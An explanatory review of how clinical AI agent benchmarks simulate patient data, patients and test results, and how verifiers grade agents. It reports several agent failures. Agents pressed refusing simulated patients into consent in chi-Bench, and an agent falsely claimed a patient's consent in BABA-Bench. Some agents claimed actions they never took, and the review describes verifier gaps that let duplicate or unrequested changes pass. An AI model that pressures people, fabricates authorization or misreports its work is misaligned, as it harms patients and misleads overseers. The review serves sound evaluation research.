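For n patients and J measures, let M = 1 if a pair has any evidence and A = 1 if its outcome is "achieved" or "not achieved". Bazgir and colleagues call a row with either outcome actionable, even if the patient needs nothing. Their main measures are:

- Missingness, 1 − (sum of M) / nJ.
- The share of actionable rows, (sum of A) / nJ.
- The share of patients who have no actionable row.
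- The share of measure descriptions that begin with one of the three most common opening words, as a sign of repetitive text.

A toy benchmark with three patients and four measures could look like this:

| Patient | HbA1c test | Blood pressure | Colon cancer screening | Flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not achieved, old result | Achieved | No evidence | No evidence |
| Ben | No evidence | Reading found, outcome unresolved | No evidence | No evidence |
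| Carla | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Achieved |

Four of the 12 pairs have evidence, so missingness is 1 − 4/12 = 67%. Three of the 12 rows are actionable, or 25%. Ben is the only one of the three patients with no actionable row, so the share of such patients is 33%. If the four descriptions begin with "Patients", "Patients", "Adults" and "Percentage", the top three opening words cover 100% of them. If all four began with different words, the figure would be 75%.

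Bazgir and colleagues compared the original benchmark with two revisions, with a version that simply filled in many of the gaps, and with aggregate operational data from a reference cohort.

| Version | Missingness | Actionable rows | Patients with no actionable row | Top three opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.44% | 12.75% | 38.94% | 100% |
| Revisions A and B | 72.19% | 20.10% | 3.11% | 55.56% |
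| Filled-in version | 59.40% | 33.36% | 0.04% | 100% |
| Reference cohort | 67.01% | 29.94% | 30.45% | 100% |

The original passed Oracle's existing utility checks, which score outputs for problems such as harmful omissions and invented facts. Its lowest average score was 0.925, against a pass mark of 0.90. A sparse chart can pass such checks because an agent with little evidence can still give safe, general advice. Bazgir and colleagues therefore treated utility as a minimum requirement and tried to improve realism without falling below it. In their formula, each utility score u must satisfy:

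```
u(new) ≥ max(pass mark, u(old) − permitted drop)
```

With a pass mark of 0.90, an old score of 0.925 and a permitted drop of 0.01, a revision would need at least 0.915.

Revision A filled in some missing outcomes as "achieved" or "not achieved", added dates and supporting facts by fixed rules, and rewrote the descriptions of the measures. This reduced the number of outputs containing a recommendation from 51 of 80 to 45. Revision B changed 16 descriptions again and raised the number to 52.

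### Why filling the gaps was not enough

The filled-in version also passed the utility checks, with a lowest score of 0.9167, but it has fewer gaps than the reference cohort. Almost every patient in it has at least one actionable row, while nearly a third of patients in the reference cohort have none. In the toy table, resolving Ben's blood pressure outcome alone cuts the share of patients with no actionable rows from 33% to zero, although it raises the share of actionable rows only from 25% to 33%. A realistic benchmark needs gaps that cluster in some patients, as they would in people who rarely see a doctor.

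Invented entries can also contradict each other. One patient in the original had no HbA1c result or due date. In the revisions, the patient has a result of 7.2% on 11 March 2026, the day the test was due. But the outcome is "not achieved", and the message to the patient still suggests scheduling a test. An agent that read the row carefully could reasonably conclude that the patient had just been tested.

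Another check looked for harmful invented facts and poorly supported statements about time. Six of 23 rows failed in the original, 7 of 22 in revision A, 10 of 22 in revision B and 13 of 21 in the filled-in version. The increase could mean the data had become more demanding, but contradictions like the one in the HbA1c row may also have caused some failures. The samples are small, and the study had no expert-labelled answers to check the scores against.

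### Why the revisions moved away from the reference cohort

Both revisions came closer to the reference cohort in missingness and actionable rows but moved further from it on the other two measures. Revision A gave an outcome to 72% of the patients who had no actionable row, and further changes brought the share of such patients far below the reference figure. Revision A also varied the opening words of the descriptions, although the reference cohort's descriptions are as repetitive as the original's. This repetition is realistic because quality programs typically use one fixed description of a measure for every patient.

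In Bazgir and colleagues' overall comparison, the average difference from the reference cohort rose from 9.70 for the original to 30.69 for the revisions. They treat internal realism and closeness to the source as separate goals. That distinction is useful, but some of what they count as internal realism might be better called richness, since more varied descriptions make the text less like the real data. On just the four measures in the table, the average difference is 9.5 points for the original, 21.7 for the revisions and 10.4 for the filled-in version. By this simple standard, the filled-in version, which they built as a bad example, is closer to the reference cohort than either revision.

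Demographic data were much messier in the reference cohort than in the benchmark. Race was unknown for 64.73% of records, language for 63.53%, and gender for 12.39%, while 11.84% had no usable age. An agent choosing patients for breast screening needs both age and gender, and between 12% and 24% of these records lack at least one.

Bazgir and colleagues measure such differences by adding up the gaps between the proportions in the benchmark and those in the reference cohort. If the language of Ana, Ben and Carla is known, the toy benchmark has 100% known and 0% unknown, while the reference cohort has 36.47% and 63.53%. The distance is 0.6353 + 0.6353 = 1.27, out of a possible 2. The full measure is a weighted sum of these distances across demographic fields. A builder could reduce the distance by deleting entries, which would make the benchmark more realistic but less complete.

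### Synthea and the quality of care

Synthea's modules follow guidelines for the care patients should receive, and quality measures track how often patients receive it. In 2019, *The validity of synthetic clinical data* compared the two by calculating four quality measures for about 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
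| Had colorectal cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for worsening COPD | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Had complications after a hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Had high blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Synthea came close to the national screening rate, which measures whether patients receive a service, but did much worse on what happens to patients afterwards. Its COPD death rate of 0.7% rests on only three deaths among 409 admissions, and a broader definition raised it to 4.7%. Only 207 patients had a joint replacement, but at the Massachusetts rate about six of them should have had complications.

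None of the 241,311 simulated patients with hypertension ever had it under control. An agent asked to list the patients whose blood pressure was still too high could therefore get full marks by naming everyone with the diagnosis, without checking any readings. Obesity was also too common among the simulated adults, at 62.6% compared with 23.3% in Massachusetts. The researchers suggested this might be because simulated patients who became obese never lost weight.

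These results come from an old version of Synthea, which had 38 modules and now has more than 90. Synthea's *Releases* list updates to the hypertension module and to demographics, and a new module for sepsis, one of the complications the 2019 study looked for. A US government project also produced technical guides to the new modules and a standard process for developing modules, according to the *Synthetic Data Challenge Factsheet*. These changes address some of the weaknesses, but only recalculating the four measures would show how much the results have improved.

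In a more recent comparison, Park and colleagues generated 11,481 patients with Synthea 4.0.0 and sorted their diagnoses into the chapters of ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. The chapter on general health status and contact with health services accounted for 56.8% of the diagnoses, and circulatory disease for only 1.4%. In *Synthetic Hospital*, the figures were 9.3% and 12.6%. Neither mix is a standard for a real hospital, because *Synthetic Hospital* draws on exam questions, which favour instructive cases, and Synthea simulates a general population. Still, an agent that reads a Synthea patient's problem list will find relatively few entries about disease.

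### Notes written by language models

Synthea mainly produces coded data, so builders who want realistic notes often turn to a language model. A model can lose much of the detail even when it rewrites a real note. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rewrite notes from the MIMIC databases. For two of the models, they broke a sample of the notes into individual facts and used Gemini 2.5 to compare the versions.

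About 90% of the facts in Llama's rewritten notes had support in the originals, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the original facts, and only 31% for notes longer than 2,000 words. Rewriting in pieces of about 150 words kept 79% but added more unsupported statements. Another model, Mistral, kept 81% overall and 72% in long notes. Some errors changed the meaning, such as blood pressure values being reported as breathing rates.

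The rewritten notes were about as good as the originals for predicting deaths in hospital, but 4% to 10% worse for assigning diagnosis codes. An agent using such notes could therefore judge how ill a patient is but miss specific details.

Notes that a model invents can have other faults. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had Llama and Mistral write mental health records for 12,960 patient descriptions. Baker, a professor of mental health nursing, examined a sample and found most of the patients' stories realistic. But referral letters explained to other mental health staff what a common type of antidepressant does, which makes a chart easier for an agent to understand. Other entries named only a class of drug, such as "antipsychotics", which made them harder to use. Some doses exceeded the recommended range, so an agent reviewing medication might correctly report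 an error missing from the answer key.

Llama also mentioned marijuana 25 times in records of White British patients and 1,189 times in those of Afro-Caribbean patients, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean descriptions, so the rate per description was about 24 times as high. An agent that summarized these charts accurately could look biased even though the bias came from the charts. Only one expert made the clinical assessment, without real notes for comparison. Both models were small, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

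In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) used a small model to write clinical notes in European Portuguese. They asked for 130 words and ten sentences per note, and the notes varied less in sentence count than real ones. The generated notes were also more predictable. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word, was 68 against 83 for real notes under one model, and 29 against 37 under another. Lopes and Félix take the lower perplexity as support for the notes' quality, but it could also mean that the notes lack the irregular wording of real ones.

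### "Clinicians could not tell it from a real chart"

Synthetic charts can look real to physicians and still make a poor test. Park and colleagues showed ten physicians five synthetic charts and five real ones from MIMIC-IV. The physicians correctly identified whether a chart was synthetic or real in 53% of 100 judgements (95% interval 43% to 63%), which is consistent with guessing. The synthetic charts therefore had no obvious feature that reliably distinguished them from the real ones.

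Before the test, though, Park and colleagues had converted the real charts to their own format. They spelled out abbreviated lab panels, cut radiology reports down to their conclusions and removed sections that only one kind of chart could have. Without these changes, the layout would have revealed which charts were real, but the changes also removed some of the difficulties an agent would face in a hospital. The sample was also small. Ten physicians judged the same five real charts, and a different five might have been easier to recognize.

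A result near 50% can also come from reviewers who do not know what to look for. Lopes and Félix had pairs of medical professionals or students judge 57 synthetic and 14 real notes. Both reviewers in a pair called 32 of the synthetic notes synthetic and only 3 real. They also agreed that 4 of the real notes were synthetic and only 2 were real, so the first result is not clear evidence against the synthetic notes. The real notes came from Brazil and the reviewers from Portugal, so some of the wording may have seemed strange to them.

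*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded visits into chart updates. Clinicians recognized 86.4% of the synthetic cases but mistook 36.5% of the real ones for synthetic. The signs they noticed included polished language, orderly turn-taking and drugs that do not exist.

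Synthetic text can be useful even when doctors can usually tell it from real text. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), two neurologists recognized every real letter. One mistook 3.3% of the synthetic letters for a doctor's work and the other 23.3%, but their comments described the synthetic letters as coherent and generally convincing. Such letters may be good enough to test whether an agent can find how often a patient has seizures.

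Some studies use ratings instead. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), three liver specialists gave 140 synthetic records an average of 4.81 out of 5 for reasonableness. The top score for patient profiles in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) means "indistinguishable from a real EHR profile". Such scores are hard to interpret unless the same people also rate real records, which might score lower because of their errors and gaps.

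Reading charts one at a time also cannot reveal faults in the population as a whole. A clinician would have no reason to suspect the chart of a patient whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment. The fault in Synthea appeared only when researchers counted all 241,311 patients with hypertension.

### The same models on synthetic and real data

Running the same agent on both kinds of chart is a more direct way to find out whether the differences matter. In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025) ran a similar test on language models, which answered questions about tables in a single turn. Half the questions used Synthea data and half used eICU, a database of real intensive-care patients. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven tasks, each with 100 questions per dataset.

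| Task | Gemini 2.5, Synthea | Gemini 2.5, eICU | GPT-4.1, Synthea | GPT-4.1, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, task 1 | 98 | 95 | 79 | 62 |
| Filtering, task 2 | 58 | 84 | 51 | 52 |
| Counting | 92 | 95 | 52 | 52 |
| Averaging | 82 | 47 | 56 | 67 |
| Adding | 83 | 36 | 48 | 36 |
| Arithmetic, task 1 | 100 | 97 | 70 | 96 |
| Arithmetic, task 2 | 100 | 53 | 84 | 11 |

On average, Gemini 2.5 scored 88% on simulated data from Synthea and 72% on real data from eICU, while GPT-4.1 scored 63% and 54%. The real data were harder overall, but not on every task.

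The pattern reversed for predicting deaths and diseases. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, GPT-4.1 scored 55.6 for deaths with simulated Synthea records and 63.3 with real eICU records, while Gemini 2.5 scored 58.7 and 61.1. Both also predicted diseases slightly better from the real data. This may be because medical knowledge helps more when the numbers come from real patients, but differences this small could be due to chance.

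Other differences between the datasets could explain these results. They used different questions and tables, and intensive-care patients are much sicker than Synthea's general population. The published results may also contain errors, since Qwen-72B has identical scores on every task in both datasets.

*PatientFlowSynth* also used both Synthea patients and edited MIMIC charts, but its instructions differed between the two. The Hyperscribe study allows a closer comparison because the same agent processed 736 real and 87 synthetic cases, and clinicians wrote grading criteria for all of them. Its main result, a median score of about 95% for the later versions, combines the real and synthetic cases.

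## Simulated test results, patients and reviewers

A real chart records only the tests that staff performed and the treatments they gave. If an agent orders a different test, the chart has no result for it, so the simulator can refuse the order, report that the result is unavailable, or invent one. Treatments cause a similar problem because later results in the chart reflect the treatment the patient actually received. Suppose a patient's potassium was 3.2, a doctor gave 30 mEq, and the next result was 3.6. An agent that orders nothing, or ten times the dose, will still find 3.6 in the chart.

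### A scan missing from the record

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a test built from 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with a few sentences about a patient. It then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and answers each request.

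In one case, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. It often hardens the long bones of both legs, so the agent ordered X-rays of them. The published case described no such X-rays. The agent's score could depend on how the simulator handles this order:

| Reply to the order | What the agent might conclude | Likely effect on the score |
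|---|---|---|
| Refused | These X-rays are not part of the case | Too low if the agent needed them, too high if it can try orders freely to see which ones go through |
| "Not available" | The doctors did not suspect a bone disease | Too low here, because the hint points away from the right diagnosis, but too high where it rules out a wrong one |
| Invented with knowledge of the diagnosis | Both legs show the typical hardening | Too high, because the result always fits |
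| Invented without that knowledge | The bones look normal | Too low, because the result contradicts the right diagnosis |

Nori and colleagues first had the gatekeeper reply "Not Available" when the case didn't contain a requested finding. In pilot studies, they found that this reply revealed which requests departed from the original investigation and discouraged other valid ways of investigating the case. They therefore had the gatekeeper return the real finding if the case contained one and otherwise invent a plausible one, without telling the agent which it was. For this patient, the gatekeeper invented X-rays that showed hardening in both legs.

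An example with invented numbers shows why a result that always fits is a problem. Suppose the agent thinks Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma are equally likely, and that X-rays show hardened bones in 90% of patients with the first and 5% of those with the second. Hardened bones would raise the probability of Erdheim-Chester disease from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025) = 95%. Normal bones would lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) = 10%. In a hospital, one in ten patients with Erdheim-Chester disease would have normal X-rays, which could mislead the agent. This would never happen with a gatekeeper that always matches its results to the diagnosis.

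Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. However, replies that are harmless individually can together point to the diagnosis. In the published transcript of this case, 12 of the 21 answers are marked as invented. The patient's thirst and frequent urination came from the real case. The gatekeeper then invented a medication list that included desmopressin, a treatment for diabetes insipidus, a known complication of Erdheim-Chester disease. When the agent asked about the drug, the gatekeeper invented a specialist who had confirmed diabetes insipidus.

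At that point the agent's leading diagnosis was a different disorder, IgG4-related disease. That changed after the gatekeeper invented a normal IgG4 level. In the last round, an invented biopsy result, the invented X-rays and a real genetic result all fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. The genetic result was strong evidence by itself, but the agent might not have ordered the test without the earlier answers.

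OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, and a version that simulated several panels of doctors reached 85.5%. The 21 physicians, all generalists who were not allowed to search for information, averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases. The physicians and o3 used the same gatekeeper, but o3 spent $7,850 per case and the physicians $2,963, so o3 probably received more invented results. Those extra results are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, giving the full case file to the program that invented results made only a small difference.

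A more serious limit is that every SDBench patient is ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often an agent diagnoses a disease in a healthy person.

### When the agent chooses a different treatment

*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles unrecorded treatments by returning to the real course of events after every decision. It divides 3,509 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV into stages, most of which end with a decision by the real doctors. At each stage, the agent can question up to four language models that play the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and a source of earlier records. Each model has access to only its own part of the chart.

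In one case, a woman with chest pain and anaemia had a camera examination of her stomach, then iron tablets, then tramadol for rib pain. An agent that chose a different procedure would still learn at the next stage that she had the camera examination. This keeps the chart consistent and prevents an early mistake from disrupting later stages. However, the agent never has to notice or repair the damage from its own decisions, which is an important part of hospital care.

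The agent also learns how many decisions of each type the stage requires. If it has to submit one drug decision, it can infer that the doctors started, stopped or changed a drug at that point. On a ward, the agent would first have to notice that something needed doing.

When an agent orders a test that isn't in the record, the laboratory returns no result and the scoring counts the request as wasted money. Such tests made up 11% to 19% of laboratory requests from three GPT models and 60% to 73% of those from four Llama and Gemma models. Many of these tests may have been unnecessary, but the rule also counts a useful test as waste if the real doctors forgot to order it.

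GPT-5.4, the best of the seven models, scored 0.51 out of 1 on diagnosis stages and 0.17 on treatment stages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative to the real treatment may count as a miss. They give partial credit for related drugs. For example, ferrous sulfate would score 0.8 in place of the ferrous gluconate that the woman received. No model averaged much more than 0.10 on drug decisions, so near-equivalents cannot account for most of the lost points. But a good treatment of a different kind can still score as low as a bad one.

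A second approach is to simulate the consequences. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposed a digital hospital, and *Asclepius* (2026) reports tests of agents in a version that simulates several hours in an emergency department. Patients arrive at different times and have hidden thresholds at which they get worse. Test results come back after a delay. A language model scores the agent's diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and decision about where the patient should go next, each from 1 to 5.

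A simulation can test decisions that a fixed chart cannot. While an agent waits for one patient's potassium result, another patient may deteriorate, and the agent has to decide whom to treat first. *CliniCARE-Bench* points out a drawback, which is that the patients' condition is wholly or partly simulated. If the builders make a patient deteriorate after one hour when a real one would stay stable for three, an agent that sensibly treats someone else first will lose points.

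*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in text consultations with simulated patients. The agent can recommend tests and drugs in its plan, but it never receives test results, and the simulator does not model how treatment affects the patient. A language model grades the plan against the known facts of the case.

This is enough to test a single remote consultation, after which the patient would go elsewhere for tests. It cannot test whether the agent would recognise that a treatment had failed. To test follow-up care, Liévin and colleagues used a separate benchmark in which each of 120 simulated patients returns for two further visits. On this benchmark, the trained agent scored 88.4% for management reasoning, compared with 80.1% before training.

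### Patients who leave things out

A simulated patient in *ResidencyRL* is a language model with a medical history, a personality and instructions about what to reveal. One patient, a 33-year-old woman named Wendi, has swollen lips. Two weeks earlier, she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this swelling. If the agent asks about her medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug only if the agent asks for its name, not if it asks a general question such as whether there is anything else it should know.

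When asked several questions at once, patients in this simulator answer only the first, and they usually keep their replies under 50 words. A patient with little medical knowledge might describe a drug by its size and colour. In 2,583 of the roughly 57,000 training cases, the patient is deliberately difficult, for example by playing down the symptoms of an emergency. The difficulty ranges from patients who give in after one direct question to those who keep up the deception for several turns.

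Before replying, the model checks its draft for eleven faults, including being too cooperative. It cannot see the agent's reasoning or tool calls, so it cannot accidentally confirm the agent's working diagnosis.

After training with these patients, the agent missed a critical question in 43.5% of difficult cases, down from 65.5%. The same process generated the training and test patients, so part of the improvement may come from learning how these particular patients hide things. On 200 cases in AgentClinic, which uses a different patient simulator, diagnostic accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%. That gain is close to the 7-point gain on Liévin and colleagues' own difficult cases, but it could be due to chance.

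Builders can also vary a patient's manner without changing the illness. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) limits each patient's answers to a fixed case record and stores communication style separately, so a talkative patient and a terse one can have the same correct diagnosis. *DischargeBench* (2026) does something similar for conversations about going home from hospital. Its 320 cases cover 16 groups of diseases, with health literacy and personality balanced within each group. If an agent explains things less well to patients with low health literacy, a difference in their diseases is unlikely to be the cause.

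Those 320 cases come from MIMIC-IV. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* introduces PhysAssistBench, a benchmark whose sessions also come from MIMIC-IV. Its code is openly available, but researchers need a data-use agreement to obtain the sessions. Real records tie a simulated patient to one person's illness, but they contain answers only to the questions that staff asked and wrote down. If the agent asks whether a patient keeps birds and the records don't include an answer, the simulator has to decline to answer or invent one, as it does with a missing test result.

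### Consent in χ-Bench

In the care-management tasks of *χ-Bench*, the agent phones patients to offer them a support program. Of the 25 patients, three are willing, seven hesitate and 15 start by refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 plays all of them, and each has four sets of rules:

- Consent triggers are things the caller can do to earn the patient's trust.
- Anti-triggers damage that trust, and some rule out consent for the rest of the call.
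- A threshold sets how many triggers the patient needs before agreeing.
- Disclosure rules govern which health topics the patient will discuss, and when.

A willing patient needs only one or two triggers. One who starts by refusing needs all of them and no anti-triggers. For an invented patient, the rule might look like this:

```
triggers = [asked_if_now_is_a_good_time,
            said_the_program_is_voluntary,
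            asked_what_worries_him]
anti_triggers = [read_out_a_checklist,
                 assumed_facts_from_his_chart]
consent = all(triggers) and not any(anti_triggers)
```

If an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each of these five things right, it would obtain consent in 59% of calls (0.9^5). Without consent, it cannot carry out the formal health assessment that comes next.

A simulated patient will discuss a sensitive topic only after the agent explains why the topic matters, says that the patient may skip it or stop, and mentions any safety limits that apply. If the agent asks about three or more sensitive subjects at once, the patient partly withdraws. These rules reward the way good nurses talk, and they make the patients much harder to interview than a model that answers every question. But a real patient might answer a clumsy question, or refuse however well the nurse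 asks.

Chen and colleagues attribute 337 of the 5,886 failed trials, or 5.7%, to what they call illegitimate consent. In these trials, the agent kept reframing and expanding its offer until a patient who had refused said yes. This percentage understates the problem because most tasks in the benchmark involve no phone call to a patient. Fifteen patients start by refusing, and each appears in three trials for each of the 30 pairs of harness and model, for a total of 1,350 trials. If all 337 failures involved these patients, agents obtained illegitimate consent in 25% of those trials.

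The "yes" might be unrealistic, because a language model could give in to pressure that would make a real person hang up. That would affect how often the agent obtains consent, but the agent was still wrong to continue after the refusal.

Agents also misuse consent a patient has freely given. In *BABA-Bench*, a patient who needed a mobility device allowed an agent to sign a consent form for his primary care office. The form also required confirmation that he had reviewed when the authority would end and how to revoke it, but the agent never asked him whether he had. It then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic he had signed a consent for the evaluation. Vasudevan and colleagues found the same false authorization for the primary care office in 16 runs. The patient's replies were clear, so an unrealistic simulation does not explain the agent's mistake.

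### Calls between doctors

Four of the insurer's tasks in *χ-Bench* begin with a peer-to-peer call, after the insurer has issued a preliminary denial and the treating doctor has objected. The agent speaks for the insurer and must defend or change the denial. Claude Opus 4.7 plays the doctor, who argues from the chart and may raise details that received little attention in the earlier review.

Two of these calls should end in approval and two in denial. An agent that always or never gave way would therefore decide two of the four correctly. To pass, the agent must also support its decision with the relevant parts of the policy.

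A treating doctor who conceded too easily would make the two denials easier, while one who presented every relevant fact in perfect order would make the two approvals easier. Four tasks are too few to show which effect is larger. In the experiment with agents on both sides, the agents missed every required call but held two that were not required, so agents also need testing on when to ask for a call.

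### Are simulated patients too easy?

Developers train language models to be helpful, which prepares them poorly to play a patient who is frightened, forgetful or embarrassed. A simulated patient may answer every question clearly and never contradict an earlier answer, which would make an agent seem better at taking a medical history than it is.

In one SDBench case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The simulated panel of doctors asked about this directly, the gatekeeper confirmed it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The o3 model alone did not ask, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. A real patient might well have denied drinking it, but Nori and colleagues describe the gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient. The case therefore shows that the panel asked a good question, but not that the question would have drawn a truthful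 answer on a ward.

The rules in *ResidencyRL* and *χ-Bench* address excessive cooperation, but they can make patients too consistent. Wendi always withholds the same fact and reveals it in response to the same question. Real patients also forget a drug, confuse two dates or remember something important as they are leaving. An agent trained on fixed rules could learn to ask for the exact name of every medicine without getting better at handling confusion.

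The most direct evidence of realism comes from *ResidencyRL*. Clinicians compared conversations from the trained and untrained agents and judged 99 of 100 cases realistic for both agents. However, the clinicians knew the transcripts were simulated and had no real ones to compare them with. A conversation can also sound natural even if a real patient would have revealed less. Liévin and colleagues excluded three of the 100 cases from the main comparison because of discrepancies in how the simulator played them.

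The conversations also differ in form from clinic visits. Real visits average about 150 spoken turns, compared with about 21 in text consultations with an earlier Google system, according to figures cited by Liévin and colleagues. They acknowledge that simulated patients still differ from real ones, and that theirs represent only English speakers in the United States.

Tests with human participants give more reason for caution. According to Lu and colleagues, HELPMed, a study in which people played the patients, reported dramatically lower accuracy than when models worked alone. This suggests that a model can answer correctly on its own and still fail to reach the right answer in conversation with a person. The models working alone had no patient to talk to, so the comparison does not show whether accuracy would also have fallen with simulated patients. The PULSE-CARE audit showed that scores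 also depend on the choice of patient simulator.

The objection is therefore strongest against absolute scores for history-taking. It is weaker when researchers compare two agents on the same patients, although patients who volunteer information help an agent that asks vague questions more than an agent that asks precise ones. Scores for obtaining consent could be too high or too low, since a simulated patient who needs every trigger before consenting may be harder to persuade than a real one. Researchers could measure the size and direction of these errors by asking trained actors to play a sample of the same cases. Liévin and colleagues call for tests with actors, followed by studies with real patients.

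## Grading an agent from the simulator's stored state

When a trial ends, the verifier can examine what the agent wrote, which calls it made, or what data the simulator now stores. State-based grading examines the stored data. In the potassium task, the verifier checks the chart for a 30 mEq order, regardless of what the agent reports.

An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to fake. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes verifiers automatically, gives the example of an agent that says it has cancelled a booking when it has not, which only the database can reveal. The system's verifiers compare the data before and after a trial, and that comparison decides every requirement it can settle. They use the agent's messages and calls only for what the data cannot show. *PatientAgentBench* reports that mainly weaker agents claimed actions they had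 not taken. It considers these the most dangerous failures, because a patient may wait for a prescription that nobody has refilled.

Grading the sequence of calls tends to be too strict. One agent may search for potassium by its code while another reads all the lab results, and both can place the right order. A verifier that compared their calls with a reference solution would fail at least one of them. But the calls are often the only evidence of whether the agent looked at the potassium result before ordering.

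The original *MedAgentBench* never stored orders, so its verifier had no new state to inspect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments, accepts this as a documented simplification. It objects to the false message telling the agent that the order went through, because the grader then uses that claim as its evidence.

### One order through a checker

A state-based checker for the potassium task can compare two copies of the server's data, one from before the trial and one from after. In this simplified version, each copy is a dictionary that maps a record's identifier to its contents:

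```
def passes(before, after):
    new = [after[i] for i in after if i not in before]
    old_intact = all(after.get(i) == before[i] for i in before)
    return (old_intact
            and len(new) == 1
            and new[0]["type"] == "MedicationRequest"
            and new[0]["status"] == "active"
            and new[0]["patient"] == "S1000042"
            and new[0]["drug"] == "40032-917-01"
            and new[0]["dose"] == 30
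            and new[0]["unit"] == "mEq")
```

| What the agent does | What the comparison shows | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the order but never places it | No new record | `len(new) == 1` |
| Orders for patient S1000024 | An order in another chart | `patient` |
| Orders 300 mEq | An order with the wrong dose | `dose` |
| Sends the order twice | Two new orders | `len(new) == 1` |
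| Orders correctly but also cancels another drug | One new order and one altered record | `old_intact` |

The copies have to cover every chart the agent can reach, or the checker will miss an order for the wrong patient. The count may also be too strict. An agent that sensibly orders a follow-up blood test creates a second record and fails, so the builder has to decide which additions are harmless.

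### Changes that nobody asked for

The last two rows of the table test whether anything happened beyond what the task required. Verifiers often omit this check. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs from two non-medical benchmarks, introduced errors by hand and checked whether the verifiers detected them. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the office software ServiceNow.

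AppWorld's verifiers rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The other nine runs did no harm because the default value was already correct.

Verifiers were more likely to miss unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to ask several coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The verifier matched new payment requests to expected ones by recipient, so it did not detect a second request to the same coworker. Duplicates like this passed in all six tasks from two templates. In WorkArena, all 36 runs with an extra form field filled in passed when the verifier ran once, after submission.

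Abrich wrote the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so these results do not show how often agents exploit such gaps. But the same gap in a clinical verifier would let an agent order 30 mEq of potassium twice and pass. A simple fix, counting the new records, rejected all six AppWorld duplicates and still passed all six correct runs.

### Code, hybrid and judge graders in PhysicianBench

Comparing records can show whether an order exists, but not whether a treatment plan makes sense. *PhysicianBench* (Liu et al.) therefore uses three types of grader for its 670 checkpoints.

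Code graders search the server for records the agent created. A checkpoint for a drug order, for example, may require a matching drug name, a dose within a set range and the right frequency. The grader ignores anything dated before the task began, so an old prescription cannot earn credit. Checking only new records is enough here because the agent has no tool for changing or deleting old ones.

Hybrid graders check free-text answers that have one correct value, such as the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A program calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and coded diagnoses. A language model finds the score in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. Because the language model only has to read a number, it is less likely to misjudge the agent's work.

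Language-model judges assess reasoning and documentation. Each judge uses a rubric that lists the required clinical points, the correct values and steps for checking them, and returns "pass", "partial" or "fail". A rubric might require a note to contain the correct lab values and reasoning specific to the patient, with no unsafe advice.

The score depends heavily on how complete the rubric expects an answer to be. Liu and colleagues found that most clinical reasoning failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were omissions, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning, and that outright wrong conclusions were rare. Some of those omissions could harm a patient, but a good specialist might also leave others out of a short reply. Physicians reviewed the checkpoints to guard against unreasonable demands, but their review did not test how the judge applied the rubrics.

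### Fixed checks and a judge in χ-Bench

In *χ-Bench*, an agent must pass both a set of fixed checks and a language-model judge. For the clinic's and insurer's tasks, the fixed checks read the stored data and event log and cover five things:

- The final status of the case.
- Its routing and assignment to reviewers.
- The structured entries at each stage, such as a decision on each policy criterion.
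- Any letters or notices the task requires.
- Writes to cases or patients outside the task, which count as failures.

The check for writes outside the task's scope would catch an agent that edited the wrong patient's case. By itself, it would not catch a duplicate letter in the right case, because that write is within scope.

In one task, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a PET/CT scan, and the insurer requires four kinds of document. The pathology report is in the chart, but nobody has added it to the request, and the consultation note does not explain how the scan would affect his treatment. The agent has to attach the report, ask for the missing explanation and resubmit the request. Fixed checks confirm that all four documents are present and that the case has moved forward.

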